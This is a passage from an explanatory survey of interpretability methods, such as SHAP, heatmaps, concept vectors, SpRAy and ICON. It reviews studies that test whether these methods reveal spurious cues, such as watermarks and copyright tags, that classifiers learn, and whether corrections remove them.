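Christoph Molnar, who writes the blog Mindful Modeler, offers a more practical defence in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*. He doesn't discuss these counterexamples, but he argues that a method that misleads in some scenario is still worth keeping if it does more good than harm overall. He points out that a feature's SHAP score in a linear model is its coefficient times its value, minus the average of that product. If a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, the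 scores reproduce the curves. He concedes that interpretation becomes "a bit tricky" when features interact.

Molnar's concession applies to both counterexamples, because both depend on interactions. In one, A matters only if one of the others is on, and in the other, the second feature matters only if the first is 0. SHAP is therefore most reliable for models simple enough to understand without it. Molnar also admits that it is hardly feasible to show whether explanation methods do more good than harm, because this would require a representative sample of real uses and a measure of success. He calls his own evidence that different methods usually agree anecdotal.

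Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the quantity it divides. In their version, v(S) is 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature case, B, C and D then score 1/3 each and A scores 0. In the two-feature case, the first feature scores 1 and the second scores 0.

They compared the rankings from this version with those from the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the first few features. They report essentially no correlation, which is accurate for handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.00, but not for a small dataset of flower measurements, where it was 0.84. Two rankings of very few features will often overlap by chance, so the high figure is only weak evidence in favour of SHAP. The low figures do not show which ranking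 is wrong, because the two scores measure different things. The new scores also have a weakness for complex models. Checking every possible input would take too long, so the software checks only a sample, and a set of features that "guarantees" the prediction in the sample may not do so for other inputs.

### Watermarks that the model did not learn

Heatmaps have a more basic problem with premise 1 if they mark the same region whether or not the model learned to rely on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed position, so the watermark was a spurious cue for "dog". In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it did not help tell them apart. The third had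 no watermarks.

They trained convolutional neural networks, a standard design for images, on each version and tested them on all three. The scores below are the percentage probability that a network correctly ranks a random picture of one animal against a random picture of the other.

| Trained on | Tested with watermark as cue | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
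| Watermark as cue | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative watermark | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row scored 13 points lower when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. The networks in the second row had not. A heatmap that reveals false reasons should therefore highlight the watermark much more strongly for the first group than for the second.

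Clark and colleagues tried five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average importance of the whole image. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, for all three groups of networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. The type of watermark used in training, informative or uninformative, explained 2% to 3%. The difference between networks trained on the two types was in the expected direction and statistically reliable, but far too small to see in a single heatmap. The ratio was highest for the networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

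Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly reflect salience, or how much a structure stands out in the picture. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, produced similar maps.

Their results do not quite show that the heatmaps were unfaithful. The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean pictures, 87.1 when watermarks were spread evenly and 84.7 when most of them were on dogs. So the watermark did affect these networks, probably by making a picture look slightly more like a cat. Networks trained on the uninformative watermark may also use it, to subtract it from the picture underneath. In both cases, a heatmap that marks the watermark could correctly show that the output depends on those pixels. But it would still not reveal a shortcut, because the reader cannot tell whether the network learned the watermark as a cue, was disturbed by it or was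 correcting for it. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a label, and maps that keep this distinction might separate the networks better.

In a further test, whose results are harder to explain away, Clark and colleagues reversed the coding of the pictures, which normally uses 0 for black and 1 for the brightest value, and repeated the experiment. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. Its formula may explain this. If the baseline is 0 everywhere, a pixel with the value 0 scores 0 whatever the network has learned, and after the reversal bright pixels have values near 0. Deconvolution and the other version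 of LRP still marked the watermark more strongly.

A second experiment, with pictures of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of the whole image instead of adding a mark. For every method except deconvolution, the importance given to brightness again varied with the brightness of the test picture, regardless of what the network had learned.

These experiments used one kind of network and each method's default settings, so other combinations may do better. The results still weaken any claim based on a heatmap alone. The finding about the copyright tag has stronger support because Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed it by editing the pictures.

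### Concept vectors and the pictures that define them

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a model's prediction is, but not what it is. Concept vectors are meant to name that evidence. An investigator collects probe images, some that show a concept such as "hooves" and some that do not, and records their activations in one layer of the network. A linear classifier then separates the two groups of activations. The concept vector u is the direction from the group without the concept to the group with it.

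To find out whether the concept matters for a label, the investigator calculates how the network's output for that label changes when the activations a move slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = (gradient of the output at a) · u

A positive sensitivity means that more of the concept makes the label more likely. A common summary is the share of a class's pictures that have positive sensitivity.

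The method assumes that u represents the concept, but the probe images determine u, and they may differ in more than the concept. Suppose a layer has one unit that detects copyright tags and another that detects hooves, and the output for "horse" depends only on the tag unit. An investigator who wants to know whether the network recognises horses by their hooves could choose the probe images in three ways.

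| Pictures with hooves | Pictures without hooves | Direction found (tag, hooves) | Sensitivity of "horse" | Conclusion about hooves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | Untagged | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | They count towards "horse" |
| Untagged | Untagged | (0, 1) | 0 | They have no effect |
| Untagged | Tagged | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | They count against "horse" |

The network is the same in all three rows, and only the second conclusion is true. The first is a false positive, and it is particularly harmful because it gives a sensible reason for a prediction that depends on a copyright tag. The mistake is in naming the direction "hooves". Checking whether the direction affects the output would not expose this mistake, because the direction does affect it.

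A vector can have this problem even when its accuracy on the probe images is high. In each row the vector separates the two groups perfectly, and it would also do so on new pictures collected in the same way. The first vector fails only on pictures that show a tag without hooves or hooves without a tag, which it ranks equally. Concepts learned from human annotations can have the same ambiguity, as Raman and colleagues found when they covered a bird's tail and the model still predicted the tail's colour. Investigators can remove the ambiguity by choosing probe images in which the concept varies independently of everything else the network might detect, but only for cues they have already thought of.

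## Detection with explanation methods

The practical value of explanations depends largely on whether they expose cues that nobody suspects, as a heatmap did with the copyright tag. Researchers can test this by planting a cue in the training data, confirming that the trained model relies on it, and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used three collections of images: X-rays of hands sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees sorted by the severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a background blur) to the training images of one class.

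To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the model had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. "Cue-reliant" and "clean" are clearer names.

They compared these models' heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images and stays below 0.005 for unrelated photographs. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The scores below are for the hand X-rays and cover four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

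| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Good result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Cue-reliant model on an image with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown cue | Cue-reliant and clean models on an image without the cue | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Cue-reliant and clean models on an image with the cue | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

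The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur, even though the models relied on both. The results differed in the same way for the knee X-rays and the dog images. The blur scores are less reliable than the tag scores because another table in the appendix lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal a cue the user does not already know about, but the unknown-cue scores alone do not prove this. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the two kinds of model did produce different heatmaps. But a user with only one model cannot make that comparison. A difference also does not necessarily indicate a fault, because two clean networks that started from different random settings might produce different heatmaps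 too.

False alarms are the more serious problem. On the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the clean models' heatmaps with the ideal map for a cue-reliant model. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.81, even though the clean models did not use the tag. With plain gradients, the clean models matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than the models that relied on the tag (0.71). As in the watermark experiment, a heatmap that marks a conspicuous object is poor evidence that the model learned to use it.

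TCAV, a method based on concept vectors, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised no false alarms. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, its scores did not differ detectably between clean and cue-reliant models.

Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a given prediction, had a similar limitation. If the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images did too, but the investigator had to choose such an image and notice the pattern. Researchers often judge the quality of these rankings by the share of top-ranked images that come from the correct class. That share was higher for models that relied on the cue, so a faulty model could look better than a sound one.

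Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not heard about possible cues gave the models that relied on these cues a median rating of 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among participants who had been told what to look for, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected the models, giving them a median rating of 2.

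### Traces that people cannot see

A heatmap might contain evidence of a planted cue that people overlook. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human reader with a second classifier. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 clean ones. The second classifier took one explanation at a time and predicted which kind of model had produced it. They trained this classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30.

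The score is the share of explanations that the second classifier assigned correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The ranges cover the three cues.

| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (shapes in a room) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps from integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the heatmaps revealed that the model had learned the cue at least 98% of the time, even when the image did not contain the cue and did not belong to the cue's class. Cardozo and colleagues judged that such heatmaps contain no obvious sign that a person could use, but they did not test this with human readers.

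Despite this result, the heatmaps may not have correctly shown the false reason. Cardozo and colleagues also made artificial heatmaps that marked exactly what each kind of model should use. On images from other classes without the cue, these ideal heatmaps scored 49%, because both kinds of model should use the shape. Real heatmaps that score 98% or more must therefore contain some other trace of how the models were trained.

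Developers could not easily use that trace to find an unknown cue. The second classifier learned from 140 models whose status the researchers knew, all involving the same cue, and anyone who could train those models would already know the cue. The experiment does show that an explanation can contain information that human readers miss.

### Grouping heatmaps by strategy

One reason people miss a cue is that they look at only a few heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the copyright tag, designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to cover a whole dataset. It has four steps:

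1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size, so that a computer can compare them position by position.
3. Link each heatmap to those most like it, and divide the resulting network into groups where few links cross.
4. Look at some images from each group and work out what they have in common.

SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier on the horse pictures. Heatmaps in one group marked the horse and rider, and those in another marked hurdles and other parts of a riding course. Those in the other two groups marked the copyright tag, one group in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

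SpRAy's main advantage over concept vectors is that the investigator does not have to suspect a particular cue. But it can only group what the heatmaps show, so it will probably miss a blur that they do not mark. The grouping also depends on the cue's position. The tag formed two groups because it lay in different places in upright and wide pictures, and a cue that could appear anywhere might not form a group.

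In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) applied SpRAy to image datasets in which very few training images contradicted the cue. They found that it performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. Such data are common in medicine, where images are scarce and a single hospital may supply most of a disease's cases.

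### Explaining one mistake

A mistake can be more informative than a correct prediction, because when a model that relies on a cue is wrong, the cue and the true label often disagree. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) take one misclassified image and look for concepts that would correct the prediction if the model found more or less of them.

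The investigator first collects a library of concepts. Abid and colleagues used 170, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur, with 100 images that show each concept and 100 that do not. They computed a concept vector for each and kept the 168 that identified their concept in new images at least 70% of the time. They scaled each vector u so that adding it once adds the largest amount of that concept seen in the examples. If a stands for the network's activations for the misclassified image, the program searches for weights w that minimise

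error for the correct label at (a + Σ wᵢuᵢ) + α Σ |wᵢ| + β ‖w‖

The first term rewards a change that corrects the label, and the other two favour small changes to few concepts. The constants α and β set the strength of these two preferences. A positive weight means adding the concept would help, and a negative weight means removing it would.

The search is also limited so that it cannot add a concept the image already contains or remove one that is absent. Abid and colleagues show why these limits are needed, using a model trained on images of dogs that were always near water or on a bed. For a misclassified dog near water, the search without limits suggested adding both a bed and water, while the search with them lowered the score for water.

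The researchers tested the method on 20 models that each sorted animals into five classes. In every model, all the training images of one class shared a cue, such as snow behind every dog. For each model, they then selected 50 misclassified images of that class that lacked the cue. The method succeeded if the planted cue was among its three highest-ranked concepts.

| Method | Planted cue in the top three |
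|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95% |
| The same idea, one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% |
| Conceptual counterfactuals on a model without the planted cue | 4% |
| Random choice | 2% |

The 4% in the fourth row matters as much as the 95%, because it shows that the method seldom identified snow as the cause when the model did not depend on it. Heatmaps failed a similar test in the dog experiment by Adebayo and colleagues.

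These conditions were favourable, however, because the library contained the planted cue and, in the main test, every training image of the class contained it too. Abid and colleagues report that the method can also detect weaker correlations, and that when the cue is missing from the library, it tends to pick similar concepts or ones that often accompany the cue. An investigator might then learn that something about winter scenes matters without learning that it is snow. The method also needs an image in which the cue or the label occurs without the other, and a test set in which they almost always occur together will contain few such images.

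The medical tests were less controlled. Abid and colleagues trained a network to recognise 114 skin conditions. Its training images of allergic contact dermatitis included 259 of the lightest skin tones and only 24 of dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified images of this condition on dark skin, the method listed dark skin among the three main obstacles to a correct label. But the network was right only 20% of the time overall, so it would have made many mistakes on this condition for other reasons.

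In another test, a model trained to detect collapsed lungs from frontal X-rays received X-rays taken from the side. In all 150 misclassified images examined, the method identified the side view as the main obstacle. The researchers knew about the difference and had put "lateral view" in the library, so the test confirmed a suspected fault rather than discovering a new one.

A fall in the scores of real concepts might warn of a cue that the library lacks. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which presents another method for scoring concepts, provides some evidence for this from a test with a shortcut planted at 11 rates from 0% to 100%. As the models relied more on the shortcut, the average scores of the real concepts fell. The correlation between these scores and the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut was 0.85 for celebrity faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. An investigator with a single model would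 still need to know what score to expect from a model that does not rely on a shortcut.

### Cues that are present and cues that matter

A network can represent a cue without relying on it. Researchers often test whether a layer represents a cue by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the cue from the layer's activations. To find out whether the network's prediction depends on the cue, they have to change the cue, or the activations that represent it, and see whether the prediction changes.

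The two tests can disagree. In the earlier example of a network with a tag unit and a hooves unit, a probe could detect hooves perfectly, yet switching off the hooves unit would not affect the output for "horse". An investigator who took a successful probe as evidence that a network relies on a feature could wrongly conclude that the network uses a sound reason, or raise a false alarm about a cue that it detects but ignores.

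*Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that information can be easy to read from a late layer while having no effect there, and can affect the prediction before a linear probe can read it. The study compares a network's activations for the same image with and without a cue, then measures locality, the share of the difference that lies in the part of the layer corresponding to the cue's position. Locality can fall as the information spreads across the layer, even while the original position still controls the prediction, which a single score for a single layer would not show.

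Researchers can combine the two tests by tracing a concept through the network. In a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between them layer by layer, the chain of internal features that carries a concept to the output is called a concept circuit. Tracing one generally takes four steps:

1. Find groups of activations that respond to the same visual pattern in each layer.
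2. Change a pattern in one layer and record which patterns change in later layers.
3. Keep the connections that also affect the final label.
4. Look at the images that activate the remaining patterns most strongly, and decide what the patterns represent.

A person has to interpret the images in the last step, so the name can still be false. But unlike a probe, the circuit shows how a pattern affects the label. According to *Inference Dynamics*, Kuhn and colleagues identified shortcut concepts inside transformers and used them to detect shortcuts and reduce their effect.

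*Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 ICML study, applies a similar approach to vision models. The researchers trained a model on data with a shortcut and used automated concept discovery to find candidate patterns. These patterns predicted the label in the biased data but not after the data changed. They remained traceable through most of the layers and weakened only in the final stage, where the network combines information from all positions.

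They then looked for the same patterns in a model trained without the shortcut. The patterns were still distinct, occupied coherent regions of the image, and lined up with the labels again once the researchers restored the biased data. So the clean model also represented the cue, and a method that only checked for the cue's presence would have flagged both models. The researchers tested reliance separately by weakening the regions that carried the shortcut, which changed how much the predictions depended on it.

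Automated discovery does not need a list of concepts, but it can miss cues too. Adebayo and colleagues examined an earlier method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for stripes or blur.

### Dividing a layer's variation among concepts

Probes and concept vectors consider one concept at a time, so they can give a high score to any concept that happens to accompany the label or another concept. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose examining all the candidates together. ICON stands for independent canonical concepts. For each layer, the method divides the variation in the activations into shares that add up to 1:

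share of concept 1 + … + share of concept k + share of the label + unexplained share = 1

The method first combines the concepts and the label into a few uncorrelated components that account for variation in the layer. It then assigns the variation in each component to the concepts and the label. When several of them could explain the same variation, it assigns that variation to the strongest contributor. For example, if a model uses a patient's sex, and sex is correlated with income in the data, the method should assign most of the variation they share to sex.

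Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on computer-drawn images, where they could calculate the true shares by changing the process that generated each image. Only 15 of the 100 concepts in their pool affected the models' activations. For each of 90 networks, they gave every method 30 randomly chosen concepts and 500 images. The error is the fraction of importance that a method assigned to the wrong place.

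| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON's advantage came mainly from ignoring irrelevant concepts. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 for ICON. But ICON's error of 0.22 means that it still misplaced more than a fifth of the importance.

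In the next test, Rane and colleagues trained ten networks on photographs of skin lesions, after adding an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. The share of the variation at the output that ICON attributed to the lens rose from about 0% to 43% as the networks relied on it more. In early layers, the lens accounted for some of the variation in both a clean network and one that had learned the shortcut, because it was visible in the test images. Its effect disappeared before the last few layers of the clean network but remained through to the output of the other.

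Rane and colleagues then checked for false alarms by testing the clean network on nine sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers on every set. The linear probe gave it up to 12%, and its score rose with the correlation in the test images although the network stayed the same. These results show the difference between representing a concept and relying on it. The probe measured a property of the audit data, which an investigator could have mistaken for a fault in the network.

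They also examined a network that used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other people. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON identified sex as a shortcut, whereas the probes gave ambiguous results. ICON found no substantial shortcut in a second network, which estimated people's age from brain scans. Rane and colleagues checked their explanations of both networks by retraining them and by testing them on different kinds of data.

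To find a cue with ICON, someone must still suspect it and put it on the list of concepts. A large unexplained share can indicate that a concept is missing, but not which one. The label itself is also on the list, as a stand-in for any valid signal that nobody has described. If a copyright tag were missing from the list and nearly always accompanied horses, ICON would probably assign much of its effect to the label "horse", and the network's use of the tag would look like a genuine understanding of horses. The rule for shared variation can also cause mistakes, because a network may use two correlated concepts, and the rule will assign too little of the effect to the weaker one.

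### Correction as a check on the diagnosis

Investigators can test a diagnosis that a model relies on a cue by trying to remove that reliance and measuring accuracy again. If the diagnosis is right, accuracy should improve on images where the cue points to the wrong label. It may fall on ordinary test images, because the cue no longer helps. If accuracy changes on neither set, the model may not have used the cue, or the correction may have failed to remove the reliance.

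An improvement is not conclusive either, because retraining can help for other reasons, such as additional data. The same procedure should therefore also be tried with a cue that the model does not use. The improvement should be measured by accuracy on suitable images rather than by new heatmaps, because retraining like that of Gao and colleagues may improve the heatmaps more than the network's reasons.

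Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced one of the best-known corrections in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). People mark the parts of each training input that should not matter, and training then minimises

label error + λ Σᵢ ( Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log p(k|x) )²

along with a standard term that keeps the model's internal settings small. Aᵢ is 1 if someone has marked pixel i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how the log probabilities of all the classes k, added together, respond to a very small change in that pixel. The penalty grows when the model is sensitive to marked pixels, and λ determines how much this counts against correct labels.

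Penalising a wrong reason does not ensure that the model adopts a right one, though. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "horse" as

w₁ × tag + w₂ × hurdle + w₃ × hooves

and people mark only the tag as irrelevant. The penalty pushes w₁ towards 0 but has no effect on the choice between hurdles and hooves. If hurdles predict the label well in the training data, the model can rely on them entirely and pay no penalty. People would have to mark every spurious cue, including those they have not noticed.

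Some false reasons cannot be marked this way. A translucent watermark over an animal shares its pixels with the animal, so marking those pixels would also penalise the classifier for using the animal. The welfare-benefit networks combined relevant facts wrongly, so marking any of those facts as irrelevant would make their rule worse. The penalty also does not address a false probability that results from a change in how common a disease is.

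Another weakness is that the derivative describes only very small changes. A slight change in a tag's brightness could have almost no effect on a model's output, even if removing the whole tag would change its answer. The penalty would then be close to 0 although the model relied on the tag.

### Which corrections worked

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under conditions meant to resemble medical imaging, with little data and a very strong link between the cue and the label. They used artificial and real images and made two versions of each dataset, one with the cue distributed symmetrically across the classes and one with it distributed asymmetrically.

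Four of the corrections need group labels, which record the class of an image and whether it contains the cue. For horses and copyright tags, the groups would be horse images with a tag, horse images without one, other images with a tag and other images without one.

| Correction | What it changes | Group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on a small set that balances the groups | Needed |
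| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Minimises the error in the worst group instead of the average error | Needed |
| P-ClArC | Suppresses the cue's direction in the activations | Needed |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the cue's direction | Needed |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds altered training images that break the link between cue and label | Not needed |

RR-ClArC extends the idea of Ross and colleagues from pixels to concept vectors, so it can in principle handle a watermark that overlaps an animal. Counterfactual knowledge distillation changes an image just enough to alter the model's prediction. If only the cue changed, the original label is still correct, and adding the changed image to the training data with that label teaches the model not to depend on the cue. Someone or something has to supply the correct label, so the method still needs outside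 knowledge.

Delzer and Bender found that the corrections based on explanations (the last three in the table) generally worked better than the other two. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Bender helped develop that method, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence. Earlier benchmarks that did not include this method have given mixed results, and in some, ordinary training matched or outperformed the leading corrections.

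The researchers ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. True labels are rarely available in practice, because someone must recognise the cue and then check every image for it. SpRAy can replace some of that work, but it has difficulty with complex features and very small groups, which limits the corrections that rely on it. A correction can therefore confirm a diagnosis only if the diagnosis was good enough to label the groups.

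Developers choosing between versions of a corrected model also need images in which the cue and the label disagree. Delzer and Bender found that a shortage of these images made the choice unreliable. Suppose the cue matches the label in 196 of the 200 images in a validation set. Developers can use only the other 4 to tell whether a correction worked, and a single changed prediction among them moves the accuracy on those 4 by 25 percentage points but the overall accuracy by only half a point. A developer who selects the model with the highest overall accuracy could therefore easily choose one that still uses the cue.

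## Detection by targeted tests and recovered rules

Someone who knows the correct rule for a task can test a classifier without any explanation of how it works. The tester uses the rule to choose inputs that a faulty model would get wrong, then runs the model on them. The test uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any kind of classifier and does not depend on whether a heatmap or a score is faithful.

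### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues propose a method with three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary cases, and continue only if it is high enough for the task.
2. Use expert knowledge of the rule to build test sets in which one condition alone decides the label.
3. Run the model on each set and compare its outputs with those that the rule requires.

They compare these sets to unit tests, which programmers use to check one component of a program on cases with known answers. The sentence pairs that exposed BERT's word-overlap heuristic tested the model's handling of word order in the same way.

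Suppose the rule grants a benefit to anyone who is at least 65 and has no more than £3,000 in capital. The test set for age contains only people with £3,000 or less, half of them under 65, so age decides every case and a model that ignores it is right only 50% of the time. The test set for capital contains only people aged 65 or over, half of them with more than £3,000.

When "or" joins the two conditions, the tester must keep one absent while varying the other. To test whether a car stops for pedestrians, the tester needs scenes without red lights. If every scene had a red light, a car that ignored pedestrians would still stop correctly each time.

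A model can pass both tests without having learned the whole rule. The pedestrian test contains clear roads and roads with a pedestrian, and the red-light test contains clear roads and roads with a red light. A car that stops for a pedestrian or a red light alone, but drives on when both appear, would pass both tests. With two conditions, the tester can add the missing combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each further condition.

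Some rules use the same fact twice. In the Dutch tort rule, a breach of statute affects both unlawfulness and the exception, so the test set for unlawfulness must exclude every case in which the exception applies, leaving 168 of 224 cases. The tester also needs to know what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. In the imputability test, a network that always predicted a duty would score 87.5%, not far below the trained networks.

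The main limit of targeted tests is that someone must already know the rule. Steging and colleagues do not specify how to construct the test sets and leave this to people who know the field. Someone who knows only part of the rule may still be able to test that part. For example, an applicant who qualifies must meet every condition, including any unknown to the tester, so changing only that person's age to 5 should change the answer. But this kind of test cannot reveal that a model ignores a condition nobody has thought of.

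Tests on photographs are harder to interpret, because a wrong label does not show whether the concepts or the rule failed. Correct labels do not rule out a false concept either, since the car whose "red light" unit also covers pedestrians would pass every test described here.

### Concepts that are enough for a label

A concept is globally sufficient for a label if every input with the concept has the label. It is globally necessary if every input with the label has the concept. Under the driving rule, a red light is sufficient for "stop" but not necessary, since the car must also stop for pedestrians. Under the benefit rule, each condition is necessary but none is sufficient. A classifier has learned a false relation if it treats a concept as sufficient when it is not, even if the concept is relevant.

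For example, negative emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for language to be abusive. An offensive joke may contain no emotional words, and people also use such words to object to abuse or to describe discrimination they have faced. A classifier that treats the words as sufficient would flag those people's posts.

*Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) tests three publicly available classifiers for this fault. The classifiers, called Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval after their training data, all use the language model RoBERTa. The challenge set consists of 280 sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate-speech detectors. Each sentence links a protected group with very negative words. Half of the sentences are hateful, and half object to such hate.

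Each classifier outputs a probability of abuse, and the user chooses the threshold above which a sentence counts as abusive. The researchers averaged accuracy over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and defined

false sufficiency = 1 − average accuracy

Because the two kinds of sentence are equally common, this is the same as

½ × (1 − (average probability for hateful sentences − average probability for the others))

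A classifier that gives every hateful sentence a probability of 1 and all other sentences 0 scores 0. One that gives both groups the same average probability scores 0.5. Jigsaw scored 0.40, Civil Comments 0.41 and TweetEval 0.50, so TweetEval gave hateful sentences and objections to them almost exactly the same average probability.

The score alone does not prove false sufficiency, because a classifier that gave all 280 sentences a probability of 0 would also score 0.5 while treating the words as harmless. Nejadgholi and colleagues rule this out by showing that all three classifiers labelled most sentences of both kinds abusive over a wide range of thresholds.

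They then tried to reach the same result without labelled sentences, using TCAV. They made a concept vector from short sentences that combine the name of a group with a word for disgust or anger. The usual TCAV score, here the share of 2,000 tweets with a positive sensitivity to the concept, was 1 for both Jigsaw and TweetEval, so it could not separate them. The researchers added a measure of how strongly the output responds:

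magnitude = sum of the positive sensitivities / number of tweets

This was 0.04 for Jigsaw, 0.05 for Civil Comments and 0.15 for TweetEval.

A second experiment used groups such as doctors and football players, with 40 abusive and 40 harmless sentences for each of four emotions.

| Emotion | False sufficiency: Civil Comments | Jigsaw | TweetEval | Magnitude: Civil Comments | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
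| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

TweetEval is worst on both the challenge set and magnitude for every emotion. Of the other two, Jigsaw always does better on the challenge set, but Civil Comments always has the lower magnitude. For anger, Civil Comments is almost as bad as TweetEval on the challenge set, yet its magnitude is only about an eighth of TweetEval's.

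Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results, and they prefer the concept-based one because it doesn't need a handwritten test set. However, the methods agree only on which of three classifiers is worst. The handwritten sentences may also be too easy to tell apart. For anger, one abusive example calls a group "abhorrent", while a harmless one describes a group as "infuriated" by injustice, so a classifier could separate them by those words alone. The HateCheck sentences are a stricter test, since words such as "disgusting" appear in both abusive and harmless ones.

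The researchers recommend using both scores only to compare classifiers, not as a pass mark, and warn that a good result does not show that a classifier is free of faults.

### Recovering rules about parts and their arrangement

When nobody can write down the rule in advance, researchers can try to recover the one a network has learned. They train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the network's labels, whether or not those labels are correct. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs to which it gives the same label as the network. If the surrogate consists of readable rules, people can compare those rules with what they know about the task.

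Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, introduce CoReX, a method that recovers rules about the parts of a picture and their arrangement. It has four main steps:

1. Trace the network's label back to the filters in its last convolutional layer. Each filter responds to a visual pattern and counts as one concept. Discard the filters that contributed little.
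2. Locate the remaining concepts in each image and record their spatial relations, such as direction, distance and overlap.
3. Search for logical rules that cover the images the network assigned to a class and exclude the others. The technique is called inductive logic programming.
4. Mask the concepts that appear in the rules by setting their filters to zero, and measure how much worse the network performs.

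In the main example, a network distinguishes teapots from vases. One rule labels an image "teapot" if the spout is to the right of the handle and both parts count in favour of "teapot". This rule covers only teapots that point to the right, so other teapots need other rules. A heatmap could mark the spout and the handle but not the relation between them.

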